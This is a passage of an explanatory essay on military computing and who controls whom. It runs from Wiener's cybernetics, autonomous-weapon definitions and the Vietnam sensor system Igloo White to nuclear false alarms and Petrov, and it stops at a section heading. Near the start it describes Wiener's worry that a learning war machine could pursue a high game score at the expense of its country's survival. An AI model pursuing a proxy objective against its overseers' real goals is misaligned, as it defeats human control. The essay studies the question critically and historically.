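# Computers as Weapons and the Question of Who Controls Whom

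## The two fears and the terms needed to judge them

Since the 1940s, armed forces have used computers to aim guns, watch for incoming attacks, sort intelligence and, more recently, find people and things to strike. These uses have given rise to two fears, and to an equally old promise that clever machines would make war rarer or end it. One fear is that machines will come to decide what people do, and the other is that some people will use machines to rule, coerce or kill others. The two are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. A reliable off switch is a good remedy when an owner has lost control of a machine, but it does not help someone whom the owner is using the machine to harm.

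### Wiener and the governing machine

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), stated both fears. During the Second World War he had worked on predicting the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns, and afterwards he refused military work. His book *Cybernetics* came out in October 1948, and on 28 December Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a passion for logic, reviewed it in *Le Monde* under a headline about a coming *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that this was bold, because few true computers existed anywhere at the time and there were none in France.

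Dubarle imagined a state that fed a machine measurements of production, markets and the average psychology of its people, and got back the most probable course of events. Drawing on game theory, the mathematics of choosing a strategy against other players, he treated politics as a very large game. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player at every level, and could offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation without needing violence. He did not think this was close. People change the rules of the political game while they play it, which makes predictions fail, as the Gallup poll's had just done in the American election of 1948. He thought the game could become stable only if a mass of players were ignorant enough for a skilled one to exploit, or if the public were willing to hand its decisions to a privileged few. By 1950 he was telling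 readers of the journal *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, revised in 1954, Wiener (1950) quoted the friar at length but thought the governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity. He worried that such machines, "though helpless by themselves", would let one person or group increase their control over everyone else. Political leaders might also govern without the machine, using techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if they had been conceived mechanically. Wiener thought this second kind of governing machine already existed on both sides of the Cold War, as a mechanical technique in the hands of "a machine-like group of men".

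A machine in this sense can be made of people. Wiener wrote that when an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little that they are flesh and blood, because whatever serves as an element in a machine "is in fact an element in the machine". He had bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations in mind. On his view, someone who passes a result along without the time, knowledge or standing to question it is also a component. This weakens the common reassurance that a computerised weapon has a human being somewhere in the chain.

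Ten years after the book's first edition, Wiener took the other fear seriously too. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it, so that its makers can always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a draughts (checkers) program that reviewed past games and adjusted the weight it gave to various features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Although the list of features it could consider was fixed, its play still surprised its human opponents.

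Wiener's second argument was about speed, and it applies even to an unintelligent machine. If a machine acts faster than people can follow, their criticism may come too late to do any good. A stop button is of little use to people who don't learn in time that they should press it. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position.

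He then applied both arguments to "push-button war". Learning machines might well come to program the pushing of the button. Their makers would have to train them on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to teach them would probably wipe out humanity first. If the scoring in the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might pursue a high score at the expense of the country's survival, even if it had no ambitions of its own. He therefore advised being quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really desire.

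### Control by machines and control through machines

Wiener feared two kinds of control, and the same weapon can involve both. In control by machines, a machine's output determines what happens and no person makes an effective decision. In control through machines, people use machines to rule, coerce or kill other people.

Suppose a colonel wants the farmers off a strip of borderland. He puts up armed towers whose software fires at anyone who carries a long object across the strip after dark. One night a tower kills a farmer who is crossing with an irrigation pipe. This is control by machines, because no person decided whether to fire that shot. It is also control through machines, because the colonel chose the strip, the hour and the rule, and the other villagers now stay away, as he wanted.

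After some complaints, the colonel adds a corporal who must press a button before each shot. The corporal has four seconds and a grainy picture to go on, and so far has pressed the button every time. The corporal probably doesn't decide anything. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence, would be enough to explain the presses, and so would fear of the colonel. Either way, the colonel has as much power over the village as before.

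### Weapons, decision support and the loop

The colonel's original towers are an autonomous weapon because, once someone activates them, they select and attack targets without further human action. That definition is close to the wording of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the American definitions depend mainly on the operator's part in selecting and engaging targets rather than on how advanced the technology is.

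This makes the category broad. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that it includes missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar and even landmines, and that it could also include a chatbot that picks out foreign users online and posts messages to them. They find it too broad for most purposes. Narrow definitions have a different problem. Britain's defence ministry used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to announce that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The broad definition seems better for the question of who controls whom, because no human decides to attack the particular person who steps on a mine, just as no human does when a very sophisticated drone picks out its target.

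A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to approve. It may include a language model, an AI system trained on text that can answer questions, give advice and act through other software. Such a system is formally distinct from an autonomous weapon, but in practice the distinction depends on how closely the person reviews its recommendations. There is little difference if an officer signs the computer's list without reading it.

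The usual shorthand for the human role is the "loop". A person in the loop must approve an attack before the weapon carries it out. A person on the loop can stop an attack but does not have to approve it. A person out of the loop can neither approve nor stop an attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only targets that an operator has selected, and treats operator-supervised weapons as the closest match for "on the loop". Terminal guidance, where software steers a drone through the last part of its flight after a person has marked the target, normally counts as semi-autonomous.

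These labels describe how people use a machine at least as much as the machine itself. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, as having an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop. Presumably a change of policy could take the operator out of the loop without any physical change to the drone.

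"Selected" is also ambiguous. Under the Pentagon's rules, an operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm 20 minutes after reconnaissance spotted the formation. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. May the swarm now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation? A person selected the formation, but the software would now be selecting the individual tanks.

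The American wording may change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the revision would matter only if it changed the definition of "autonomous weapon system" itself.

### Is autonomous control human control?

Some people think the first fear rests on a confusion. Their argument appeared in July 2018 on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), under the section heading "Autonomous control is human control". The ICRC does not treat posts there as its own position. On this view, an autonomous weapon is a weapon connected to a computer that runs software written by people. The software may follow a fixed series of steps or contain a procedure for learning from the surroundings. In both cases people defined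 the process, and unless something malfunctions, that process determines what the weapon does. The weapon is therefore the means by which people exercise control, even when nobody can watch or intervene, and it never takes over from its operator.

On this account, choosing between an autonomous weapon and an ordinary one means choosing between a human decision made earlier and stored in software and a human decision made during the attack. The character of the decision changes. An operator may still pick individual targets, or may decide only something broader, closer to a policy, and leave the software to apply it.

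Meaningful human control is the disputed standard that people must understand, direct and be able to stop a weapon's use of force. The author concluded that it requires whatever measures, human or technical, keep an operation within the commander's intent and the law of armed conflict, the treaties and customs that oblige attackers to spare civilians, take precautions and keep harm proportionate. Sometimes those measures will include a person in or on the loop and sometimes not. There may be other reasons to insist on a person, such as the dignity of the people under attack or the worry that governments will go to war more readily when their own soldiers stay at home, but the author wanted those argued separately.

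Part of this is surely right. Lundgren and Wood likewise hold that machines only execute processes and do not make decisions in any sense that matters to ethics or law. A commander who accepts this argument also cannot use the computer as an excuse. Wiener rejected that excuse too, warning that anyone who throws responsibility on a machine will find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind".

Readers who commented under the post questioned the word "control". One understood how programmers control a weapon before it starts to learn, but not afterwards, because they cannot anticipate what it will learn. The author replied that developers would have to restrict the range of behaviour a weapon could learn and verify the result like any other program. The author conceded that it was still an open question whether developers must foresee every change or only keep behaviour within acceptable limits,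 and whether a weapon needs a new legal review each time it learns something significant. The author said the answers could change the debate.

This reply requires what Wiener called constraints, features of a machine's behaviour that learning cannot alter. In his example, a learning machine built to play chess may turn without notice into a machine for doing something else if its constraints leave out the rules of chess. "Do not attack civilians" is harder to write as a constraint than the rules of chess, because the software must first recognise a civilian, and it may fail to. The law may rule out weapons that go on learning in the field. Lundgren and Wood think such weapons almost certainly could not pass the testing that international law requires, so using them would be illegal. A much larger class of weapons uses software that learned from examples beforehand and then stays fixed. Nobody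 wrote the rule these weapons use to tell a rifle from an irrigation pipe either; people chose the examples and the tests, and training produced the rule.

Another reader asked what was "meaningful" about control that works only in a limited range of situations and only if everything goes to plan. The author replied that one has to judge all the forms of control together, live inputs and software alike, and use a weapon only so far as it can satisfy the legal and ethical constraints. This is sound advice, but it considerably weakens the claim that autonomous control is human control, because it makes human control something that a weapon's users must achieve and may not. A third commenter came closest to the argument's weak point, and doubted that a programmer's decision to build software in a certain way corresponds to the system's later assessment that a particular object is a military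 target.

The argument therefore establishes only that people write the programs. People wrote the draughts program that Wiener described, and it still beat its programmer. Control in his sense also requires timely information and a way to act on it, and the people who wrote a program may have neither. Similarly, under the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations expert group on these weapons, a system can count as autonomous even if a human operator set the parameters of its targets.

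It also matters which humans are in control. If the post is right that every autonomous weapon is an instrument of somebody's will, that does not reduce the fear that some people will control others through machines. The colonel controlled the farmer with the pipe, and that counts as human control in the post's sense.

### What to ask of each case

It is therefore better to start by asking who set the rule for what counts as a target than by asking whether there was a human in the loop, which is too blunt a question for real weapons. The colonel set the rule for the towers, but where software learned the rule from examples, a commander, several engineers and whoever labelled the pictures may each have shaped it.

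The next question is who could have refused in time. That person needs Wiener's timely information, a working means of stopping the attack and, like the corporal, enough standing to say no to a superior. A separate question is whether the machine did what its directors wanted. A tower that shoots a farmer because its camera mistook a shadow for a rifle has not done what the colonel wanted, but one that shoots him for carrying a pipe has applied the colonel's rule, and better engineering would only make it apply that rule more reliably.

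Two further questions are who gained power over whom and who answered for it afterwards. The first has an answer even when the equipment works perfectly and the operator is wide awake. On the second, the 2018 post is right that legal duties stay with people. But when the colonel set the rule, an engineer wrote the software and the corporal pressed the button, each can blame the other two.

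## Promises of war without soldiers, and their test in Vietnam

### Tesla's boat

Half a century before Wiener wrote about push-button war, Nikola Tesla built a small crewless boat and steered it by radio. Smithsonian Magazine's *Nikola Tesla’s Amazing Predictions for the 21st Century* recounts that he showed it at the 1898 Electrical Exhibition in New York's Madison Square Garden. He received an American patent for it that November.

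Tesla's patent, *Method of and Apparatus for Controlling Mechanism of Moving Vessels or Vehicles*, describes how an operator steered the boat. The operator turned a handle on a box in one direction past four stops, and each move to the next stop sent out a short burst of electrical waves. On the boat, a circuit tuned to those waves contained a cylinder of metal grains that normally blocked the current. When a burst arrived, the grains conducted current to a magnet, which released clockwork that turned a drum by a quarter-turn. The drum's four positions moved the rudder to port, held it, moved it to starboard and held it again. The clockwork also flipped the cylinder end over end, which reset the grains for the next burst. Tesla reported that he could tune fifty or a hundred receivers to separate signals, so one operator could direct several vessels at once.

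Tesla suggested using such craft as lifeboats, to carry mail and to catch whales. But he thought they would be most valuable in war, where their "certain and unlimited destructiveness" would tend to bring permanent peace. Within two years he had given up this idea. In *The Problem Of Increasing Human Energy*, a magazine essay of June 1900, he wrote that he had long expected very destructive guns to stop war and now thought this "a profound mistake".

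Tesla's evidence was that people put more effort into war after gunpowder than before. Someone who saw it make a knight's armour ridiculous might well have expected warfare to end, since bodily strength and skill suddenly counted for so little. Tesla thought every new weapon increased the effort put into war, because it drew fresh talent into improving on it. He was also unconvinced by the argument that defences were outgrowing attack, since warships would still meet on the high seas even if a country made its harbours impregnable. He did not expect flying machines to end war either, and predicted that men "will fight on merrily".

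Tesla's own solution was to remove soldiers from battle. He expected weapons to become faster and more powerful while needing fewer people to operate them, so fewer people would die. Eventually only machines would fight, and the nations would watch as "interested, ambitious spectators". He argued that bloodshed keeps up "barbarous passion", so war without bloodshed would let that passion die, and permanent peace could follow.

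Tesla's 1898 boat could not do this alone, because it had only the operator's mind, which he called a "borrowed mind". He meant to build a machine with its "own mind" that would obey orders given far in advance, distinguish what it ought to do from what it ought not, and record impressions that would change how it acted later. He was describing roughly an autonomous weapon that learns, sixty years before Wiener wrote about the draughts program.

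Tesla's machines could end war only if the side whose machines lost accepted the result, and he never explained why it would. Suppose two countries send crewless fleets to fight over a port, and one fleet sinks the other. The losers still hold the port and probably have rifles to defend it. If the inhabitants refuse to hand it over, the surviving boats must either go home or fire on them. The inhabitants may give in, as countries sometimes do after losing a navy, but they would do so because of what the boats could do to them next, so the threat of bloodshed would still decide the matter. A country that expected to lose the contest of machines would also have good reason to skip it and attack the other side's operators, factories or cities.

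Tesla's account of why people fight further weakens his case. He wrote that war involves some of the most sacred human sentiments, and he doubted whether men unwilling to fight for a high principle would be good for anything. People who fight for such reasons are unlikely to stop because their boats have sunk. Bloodshed surely feeds hatred, but it is also one of the main reasons people want wars to stop, so governments that could fight without it might fight more often.

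One reviewer of the 1900 essay, in an article reprinted by Tesla Universe, called the rival fleets "beneficent Frankensteins". Tesla kept changing his mind about how to achieve peace. In the Sunday Eagle's *Tesla Says Electricity Will End Wars* (1916), he said that no weapon was too frightful for men to fight with and that each new one soon met its antidote. By then he was relying on wireless communication to bring peace by making peoples understand each other. In the 1930s he turned to defence. *A Machine to End War*, by Tesla and Viereck, describes a beam of particles that could destroy anything within 200 miles and so make every country safe from attack, although in 1900 he had argued that an impenetrable wall around every country would be very bad for human progress. He admitted that there might be several destructive wars before the world accepted the beam.

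### Leisure, slavery and military superiority

In the interview with Viereck, Tesla also said that in the twenty-first century robots would take the place slave labour had occupied in ancient civilisation, leaving people free to pursue higher aspirations.

Wiener made the same comparison in *The Human Use of Human Beings* and drew a grimmer conclusion. He argued that if the automatic machine is the economic equivalent of a slave, anyone who competes with it must accept a slave's conditions, and he expected severe unemployment. He still hoped the machines would bring leisure, though on this view their owners would decide who got it. By the 1954 edition he had met business managers who seemed to him to understand that they should use the machines to give people more free time and richer lives, not just to make a profit.

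Frank Herbert put the pessimistic version into his novel *Dune* (1965), set thousands of years after a revolt against thinking machines. An old woman tells the young hero that men once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but that this only "permitted other men with machines to enslave them". This is Wiener's fear of other people, but the line also suggests how it connects to his other fear. People who have stopped thinking for themselves are easier to rule, so a habit of deferring to machines may let the machines' owners take over.

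Two years later, in 1967, the poet Richard Brautigan gave away printed copies of *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* in San Francisco. The poem imagines a "cybernetic meadow" where mammals and computers live in harmony and people are free from labour and back in nature. Readers have never agreed on whether he was joking. He left out who would program the machines or who could turn them off, which would be strange in a sincere proposal but could be the point of a satire. One verse describes a forest full of "pines and electronics", and that same year American aircraft began dropping microphones into the forests of Laos.

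Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took the title of his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* from the poem. The essay is mostly hopeful and predicts that powerful AI could compress decades of medical progress into a few years and lift many people out of poverty. Amodei was much more guarded about war. He saw no strong reason to think AI would inherently favour peace or democracy, because conflict is adversarial and the technology can help both sides. He therefore wanted a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI, restrict its adversaries' access to chips, and use the lead to achieve "robust military superiority". The coalition would then offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy.

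Tesla wanted machines to make war harmless, whereas Amodei's plan uses them to make one side too strong for others to fight, so peace depends on how that side behaves. That side would be in much the same position as Dubarle's state with its governing machine. Amodei would presumably answer that someone will have this superiority, and that an autocracy would use it worse. That is a serious argument for preferring one dominant power to another, but countries outside the coalition would still have no way to hold its members to their promises.

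He returned to the problem in January 2026 in a darker essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He still wanted democracies to arm themselves with AI, but gave more weight to the danger that their governments would use it against their own citizens. His rule was that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

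### How a tremor became an air strike

The United States had already tried to win a military advantage with sensors and computers in Vietnam. In October 1969 General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces there and was now the Army's chief of staff, told a friendly audience that his troops had had plenty of firepower and helicopters but often could not find the enemy. In *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, he predicted that data links, computers and automated fire control would allow an army to locate, track and target enemy forces "almost instantaneously". He thought the "automated battlefield" was no more than ten years away, and was confident that Americans would applaud whatever replaced "the man with the machine".

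Westmoreland promised less than Tesla had. He still saw a need for skilled soldiers and mobile forces, and expected the computers to help commanders make decisions. Machines would do more of the fighting on the American side, but he said nothing about the enemy having them, so they would be fighting people.

His confidence came partly from the electronic sensors that American forces were already using. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) traces their history to January 1966, when Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and part-time Pentagon consultant, proposed a 160-mile barrier of mines, wire and ditches across Vietnam and Laos. If it stopped North Vietnamese troops and supplies from moving south, the United States could stop bombing the North. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had lost faith in the bombing and took up the idea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that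 it would take six or seven divisions to clear and secure the ground. Westmoreland also opposed it, arguing that any fence, even an electronic one, would need soldiers close by to shoot at whoever tried to cross it.

McNamara asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists who advised the government, to study the barrier over the summer. They recommended adding air-dropped mines and battery-powered sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that supplied the communist forces in the South. In September he started the project without waiting for the chiefs to comment on the study. The project had priority for money and materials. It produced some odd proposals, including one for pigeons that would land on enemy trucks and explode, which the planners abandoned partly because the birds could not distinguish communist trucks from others.

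The barrier across South Vietnam came to little. The part in Laos survived under the code name Igloo White, and it belonged to the Air Force, the service that had most opposed the scheme. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*, the campaign there relied on electronics because Laos was neutral and Washington did not allow large numbers of American ground troops into the country. The equipment therefore made it easier to wage a campaign where an army could not go. President Nixon did not publicly acknowledge American military involvement in Laos until March 1970, so American voters had little chance to object during the campaign's first years. McNamara, who had overruled the objections inside the Pentagon, left office in February 1968, before the system had operated for a full dry season in Laos.

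A typical signal came from a seismic sensor, a 31-inch spike that an aircraft had dropped into the ground. Only its antenna showed, disguised as weeds. When a truck drove past, the sensor detected the tremor and transmitted a radio signal with a code identifying the sensor. The signal was too weak to reach the control centre in Thailand, so aircraft circled the trail day and night to relay it. Until late 1970, most of these aircraft were EC-121Rs, converted airliners with crews of 17 or 18.

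The relay aircraft sent the signal to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom, an air base near the Mekong River. About 400 Air Force people worked there in a unit called Task Force Alpha. Two IBM 360-65 computers held detailed maps of the trail and the position of every sensor. Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings of five or six, in the hope that at least three would survive. When the sensors in a string went off one after another, the order and timing gave a convoy's direction and speed. Analysts could then predict when the convoy would reach a given stretch of road.

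The centre passed its prediction to an airborne command post that took its orders from the Seventh Air Force in Saigon. The command post assigned strike aircraft, which might arrive within five minutes, and a controller in another plane often guided them in. In some operations Task Force Alpha's own controllers gave pilots the course, altitude and speed for the bombing run, and the pilots flew to coordinates that other people had worked out with the computers' help. In either case the pilots bombed an area rather than individual trucks. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in February 1971 that the sensors could not locate a truck accurately enough to target it, and that "we never actually 'see' the trucks as point targets".

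Igloo White was thus a decision-support system with several people in the loop. In principle, an analyst, a controller and a pilot could each have called off an attack. But in a strike that relied on the sensors alone, none of them saw the target, and they approved an estimated position on a map. Unlike the people watching the screens in Thailand, the relay crews could listen to the microphones on some of the sensors.

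Like a pigeon, a seismic sensor could not tell a communist truck from any other. The planners had in effect decided beforehand that traffic on those roads was the enemy's. Igloo White's targets were stretches of road and the vehicles probably on them. Later systems that rank targets, such as those behind Israel's computer-generated target lists in Gaza, would single out individual people.

### Trucks claimed and trucks counted

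American forces planted about 20,000 sensors during the operation. The batteries ran down after a few weeks, so aircraft had to keep dropping replacements. The common seismic model cost $619 in 1972 prices, and a more elaborate engine detector cost almost $3,000. The sensors were a small part of the total cost. McNamara had expected to spend about $1 billion on the barrier. Estimates put the design and construction of Igloo White at $1 billion to $1.7 billion and its running costs at about $1 billion a year. Another estimate puts the bombing it supported at about $18 million a week, or nearly $1 billion a year, so the estimates for running costs and bombing may overlap.

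In return the Seventh Air Force reported a rapidly growing number of trucks destroyed or damaged. Traffic on the trail was heaviest in the dry season, from November to May, and the claims ran as follows:

| Dry season | Trucks claimed as destroyed or damaged |
|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 |

The Air Force did not publish how many of these were due to the sensors, and many strikes did not depend on them. The most effective truck killer, the AC-130 gunship, mostly found its own targets, using night cameras and a device that could detect a truck's engine from ten miles away.

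Few people in Washington believed the totals. In April 1971 the staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote that even Air Force officers generally reduced them by about 30 percent, and that the latest annual figure was far higher than the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted the pilots' claims by 75 percent. As Air & Space Forces Magazine points out, that formula was arbitrary too, and the CIA's own reports were not always accurate.

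The choice of discount greatly affects any judgement of the system. At $1 billion a year, each truck destroyed or damaged in the record season cost $50,000 if the Air Force was right, and $200,000 if the CIA was. Both figures understate Igloo White's cost per truck, because they credit it with every truck that the gunships found on their own.

The best defence of the claims came later, from the Air Force historian Eduard Mark. He compared them with the number of trucks that North Vietnam had imported from its allies and found a rough correspondence. He concluded that there was no "gross discrepancy" that would rule the claims out, though he did not think this proved them. But by one count North Vietnam imported only 6,000 trucks between 1968 and 1970, while the Air Force claimed 16,000 over the two dry seasons in that period. Imports did rise sharply in 1971. Some of the gap may also come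 from trucks counted as "damaged", because mechanics could repair a truck and pilots could then hit it again, adding it to the total twice.

Trucks were only a means of moving supplies. Americans claimed that bombing destroyed 80 percent of the material that started down the trail, but the Vietnamese military's history puts the loss at 15 percent. The Vietnamese historians had a reason to play down their losses, but Thomas Thayer, an American defence analyst, also concluded that more than two-thirds of the cargo got through. He estimated that only about a twentieth of North Vietnam's imports went down the trail. If so, the North could probably replace even heavy losses by sending more.

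### Buckets in the trees

The North Vietnamese soon learned about the sensors. They destroyed the ones they found, avoided others and set some off on purpose. Some American sensors, which crews called "people sniffers", detected chemicals in sweat and urine, so the North Vietnamese hung buckets of urine in the trees. They also drove animals along the trail. Frogs, wind and thunder also caused false alarms.

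These tricks were cheap, and they exploited a weakness that faster computers could not fix. The computers received sensor activations, and one caused by a water buffalo could look much like one caused by something else. Anyone who could get near a sensor could therefore put a mark on an American screen, and might even get the Air Force to bomb a road with only livestock on it.

Some of the North Vietnamese seem to have taken the equipment lightly. On one recording, a sergeant tells a soldier to climb a tree and fetch a sensor's parachute, because he wants the cloth for his girlfriend's dress. On another, which the Air Force played to a Senate committee, a work crew chops down a tree to get at a sensor in its branches, and the tree falls on them. The senators could hear the screams. Tesla had imagined nations as spectators of a contest without blood, but in Vietnam only the American side was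 a spectator, and people on the other side were still hurt.

The Americans also lost hundreds of aircraft in the air campaigns over the trail. To put fewer people at risk, the Air Force replaced the big relay aircraft with the QU-22, a small single-engined plane. It was designed to fly with or without a pilot, but it carried one on every operational mission.

### The case for the sensors

The sensors did much better at Khe Sanh, a Marine base near the Laotian border that North Vietnamese troops surrounded in January 1968. Commanders diverted the sensors meant for the barrier in South Vietnam to defend the base, and aircraft planted 316 of them there in 44 strings. The Marines, who had disliked the barrier and at first distrusted the sensors, came to rely on them and credited them with about 40 percent of the intelligence that reached the centre directing the base's supporting fire.

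The defenders there had a small area to watch, and the attackers had to come to them. Marines and guns were already in place, so the sensors had the covering fire Westmoreland had said a fence needed. The Marines also had other ways of learning what was outside the wire, and would have found out quickly if the sensors were badly wrong. In Laos, by contrast, the sensors covered parts of a huge and changing network of roads, with few Americans on the ground to check the results.

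Even in Laos, the system detected tens of thousands of trucks at night and under trees, where pilots had previously hunted for them one by one. Bombers once hit a fuel or ammunition store that the sensors had located, and the cloud from the explosion rose 8,000 feet. Compared with bombing the trail without sensors, the system probably did help. *The War against Trucks*, Bernard Nalty's official Air Force history, opens with the warning that what seems flawless in theory may fail in combat, but also that what fails on one battlefield may succeed on another years later. Khe Sanh and Laos suggest that the same equipment can succeed on one battlefield and fail on another in the same year.

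### What the computers controlled

Igloo White did not control the enemy's supplies, but it may have had more influence over how American commanders saw the war. "We wire the Ho Chi Minh Trail like a drugstore pinball machine," an Air Force officer told a journalist in 1971. He said the enemy used to have darkness and trees to hide in, and "now he has nothing". Someone in a dark room in Thailand, watching lights move down the trail on a wall display, might easily have come to believe this.

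The Americans did not leave all their thinking to the computers. The kill claims came from aircrews, and crews in earlier wars had exaggerated without computers. Neither the Air Force officers who cut the totals by 30 percent nor the CIA showed automation bias. The Seventh Air Force, rather than Task Force Alpha, kept control of the strikes, and it ruled that the sensors would supplement its other methods of finding targets without replacing them.

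The system's influence was probably narrower than that. It gave commanders a great deal of information about vehicles on the roads that had sensors, and very little about anything else. To detect people on foot, the Americans had planned to scatter tiny mines whose explosions would trigger the sensors when someone stepped on them, but the mines decayed in the heat and damp of Laos. At the height of the bombing the North Vietnamese were building a mile or two of new road every day, and the Americans did not know about some entire routes. The number of trucks hit was easy to report and went up every year, but the sensors could not measure how much reached the South, which mattered more.

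Silence from the sensors was especially hard to interpret. It might mean an empty road, dead batteries or a convoy on another road a few miles away. After January 1972 the sensors registered a big drop in truck traffic through southern Laos, which looked like success. That spring North Vietnam launched a major invasion of the South. Some of its tanks had come all the way down the trail, and Igloo White had not detected them.

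## Nuclear warning and launch, from the 1983 false alarm to language models in simulated crises

Igloo White failed to detect tanks in 1972. A warning system can also make the opposite mistake and report an attack that is not happening. If the country it warns has nuclear weapons, a false alarm could do far more damage than a missed convoy, so it matters who checks the alarm and what they can do about it.

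### SAGE and the bombers

The American air force used computers in air defence well before Vietnam. SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was the first large computer system for directing weapons. Its first direction centre opened in June 1958, and within a few years more than twenty were in use to detect Soviet bombers. A typical centre was a windowless, four-storey concrete blockhouse with an IBM computer that filled one floor.

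Radar stations sent the positions of aircraft by telephone line to the computer, which combined them into one picture of the sky. Operators pointed a light gun at a blip to get more information about it. They first had to decide whose aircraft it was, mostly by checking it against flight plans, and if nothing matched they could send a fighter to look. If the aircraft seemed hostile, an officer chose which fighters or missiles to send against it. The computer then worked out an interception course and could send steering commands directly to a fighter's autopilot. The pilot did little of the flying for part of the flight, but could still look at the target and fire.

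SAGE also directed pilotless missiles called Bomarcs, some of which carried nuclear warheads. Once someone launched a Bomarc, the computer steered it towards the bomber, and the missile's own radar took over for the last few miles. There was no pilot to change course or hold fire, so people effectively made no decisions after launch.

SAGE therefore did the arithmetic, while people judged who was hostile and whether to attack. This worked tolerably well against bombers, which took hours to arrive. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour, and SAGE could not stop one. By the time the network was complete, the Soviet Union had such missiles. Neither side had a reliable defence against the other's missiles, so each relied on the threat of retaliation. Because an attack might destroy missiles in their silos, both sides also prepared to launch on warning, before the first explosion, although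 a launch based on a false warning would be catastrophic.

In November 1979, American screens falsely showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers contacted the radar stations, checked the satellite data directly, and found no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty chip worth less than a dollar caused the displays to show many missiles that did not exist. Officers became suspicious because the number of missiles kept changing for no apparent reason.

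### The night of 26 September 1983

The best-known false alarm was Soviet and came at a tense time in 1983. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to put new missiles in Western Europe. Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel and engineer, was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow. The centre received signals from Oko, a set of satellites that watched American missile fields for the heat of a launch.

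Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and the system reported that one intercontinental missile had taken off from the United States. It rated the reliability of this report as high. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The system then reported more launches, until it showed five missiles on their way.

Petrov had no authority to launch weapons. His orders were to report the system's warnings up the chain of command, where the general staff and political leaders would have had perhaps a quarter of an hour to decide what to do. Instead, he called the alarm false, relying on his own judgement over what the system showed.

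Petrov later gave several reasons for treating the alarm as false. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to strike back with nearly everything it had. Oko was new, and he knew its faults because he had worked on it. The operators watching the satellites' visual images saw no missiles. Ground radar had not detected any either, though this proved little at first, since missiles would take some minutes to rise above the radar's horizon. Petrov could not be certain until no missiles arrived, and in later interviews he put his confidence at the time at around fifty-fifty.

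Investigators concluded that, from the satellites' orbits, sunlight reflected off high clouds had looked like the flare of a launch. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence units, at first praised Petrov, but an inquiry then reprimanded him for not filling in the duty log during the alarm. Petrov replied that he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He thought he received no reward because it would have drawn attention to the generals and scientists responsible for the faulty system. He moved to a less sensitive post and retired early. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s, when Votintsev wrote about it. Petrov then received several foreign prizes, and died in 2017.

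### What one refusal can prove

Petrov may have saved the world, as people often say, but his superiors would also have had a say before any launch. They too might have questioned an attack with only five missiles and waited for the radar. We can't know, because he reported a false alarm and they never had to decide.

The incident proves that a person can stop a machine's error from being passed on. A procedure that forwarded every high-confidence satellite report would have forwarded this one. Petrov had most of what Wiener thought control required: timely information, some of it independent of the satellites, and a way to act on it. He also had enough standing for his superiors to take his word. People without these advantages may do much worse, and experiments have found that many people accept a machine's advice even when other instruments contradict it.

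It is harder to say whether Petrov's decision shows that human judgement is reliable. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm on one night in a thousand, and an enemy really attacks on one night in a hundred thousand. Even if the system never misses an attack, only about one alarm in a hundred will be genuine. An officer would therefore usually be right to doubt an alarm, but the same reasoning would lead him to doubt a real attack. Nor can we use the historical record to distinguish good judgement from a fixed habit of disbelief. No nuclear attack has happened since 1945, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would have the same perfect record as one who considered each carefully.

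Petrov's best argument, that a handful of missiles is not a real attack, also had a weakness. The rule would have been easy to program into software, but an enemy who knew it could then have fired a handful of missiles at the places where the Soviet leaders lived and worked. If the leaders had died, there might have been nobody left to order the rest of the Soviet arsenal to fire.

### Perimeter

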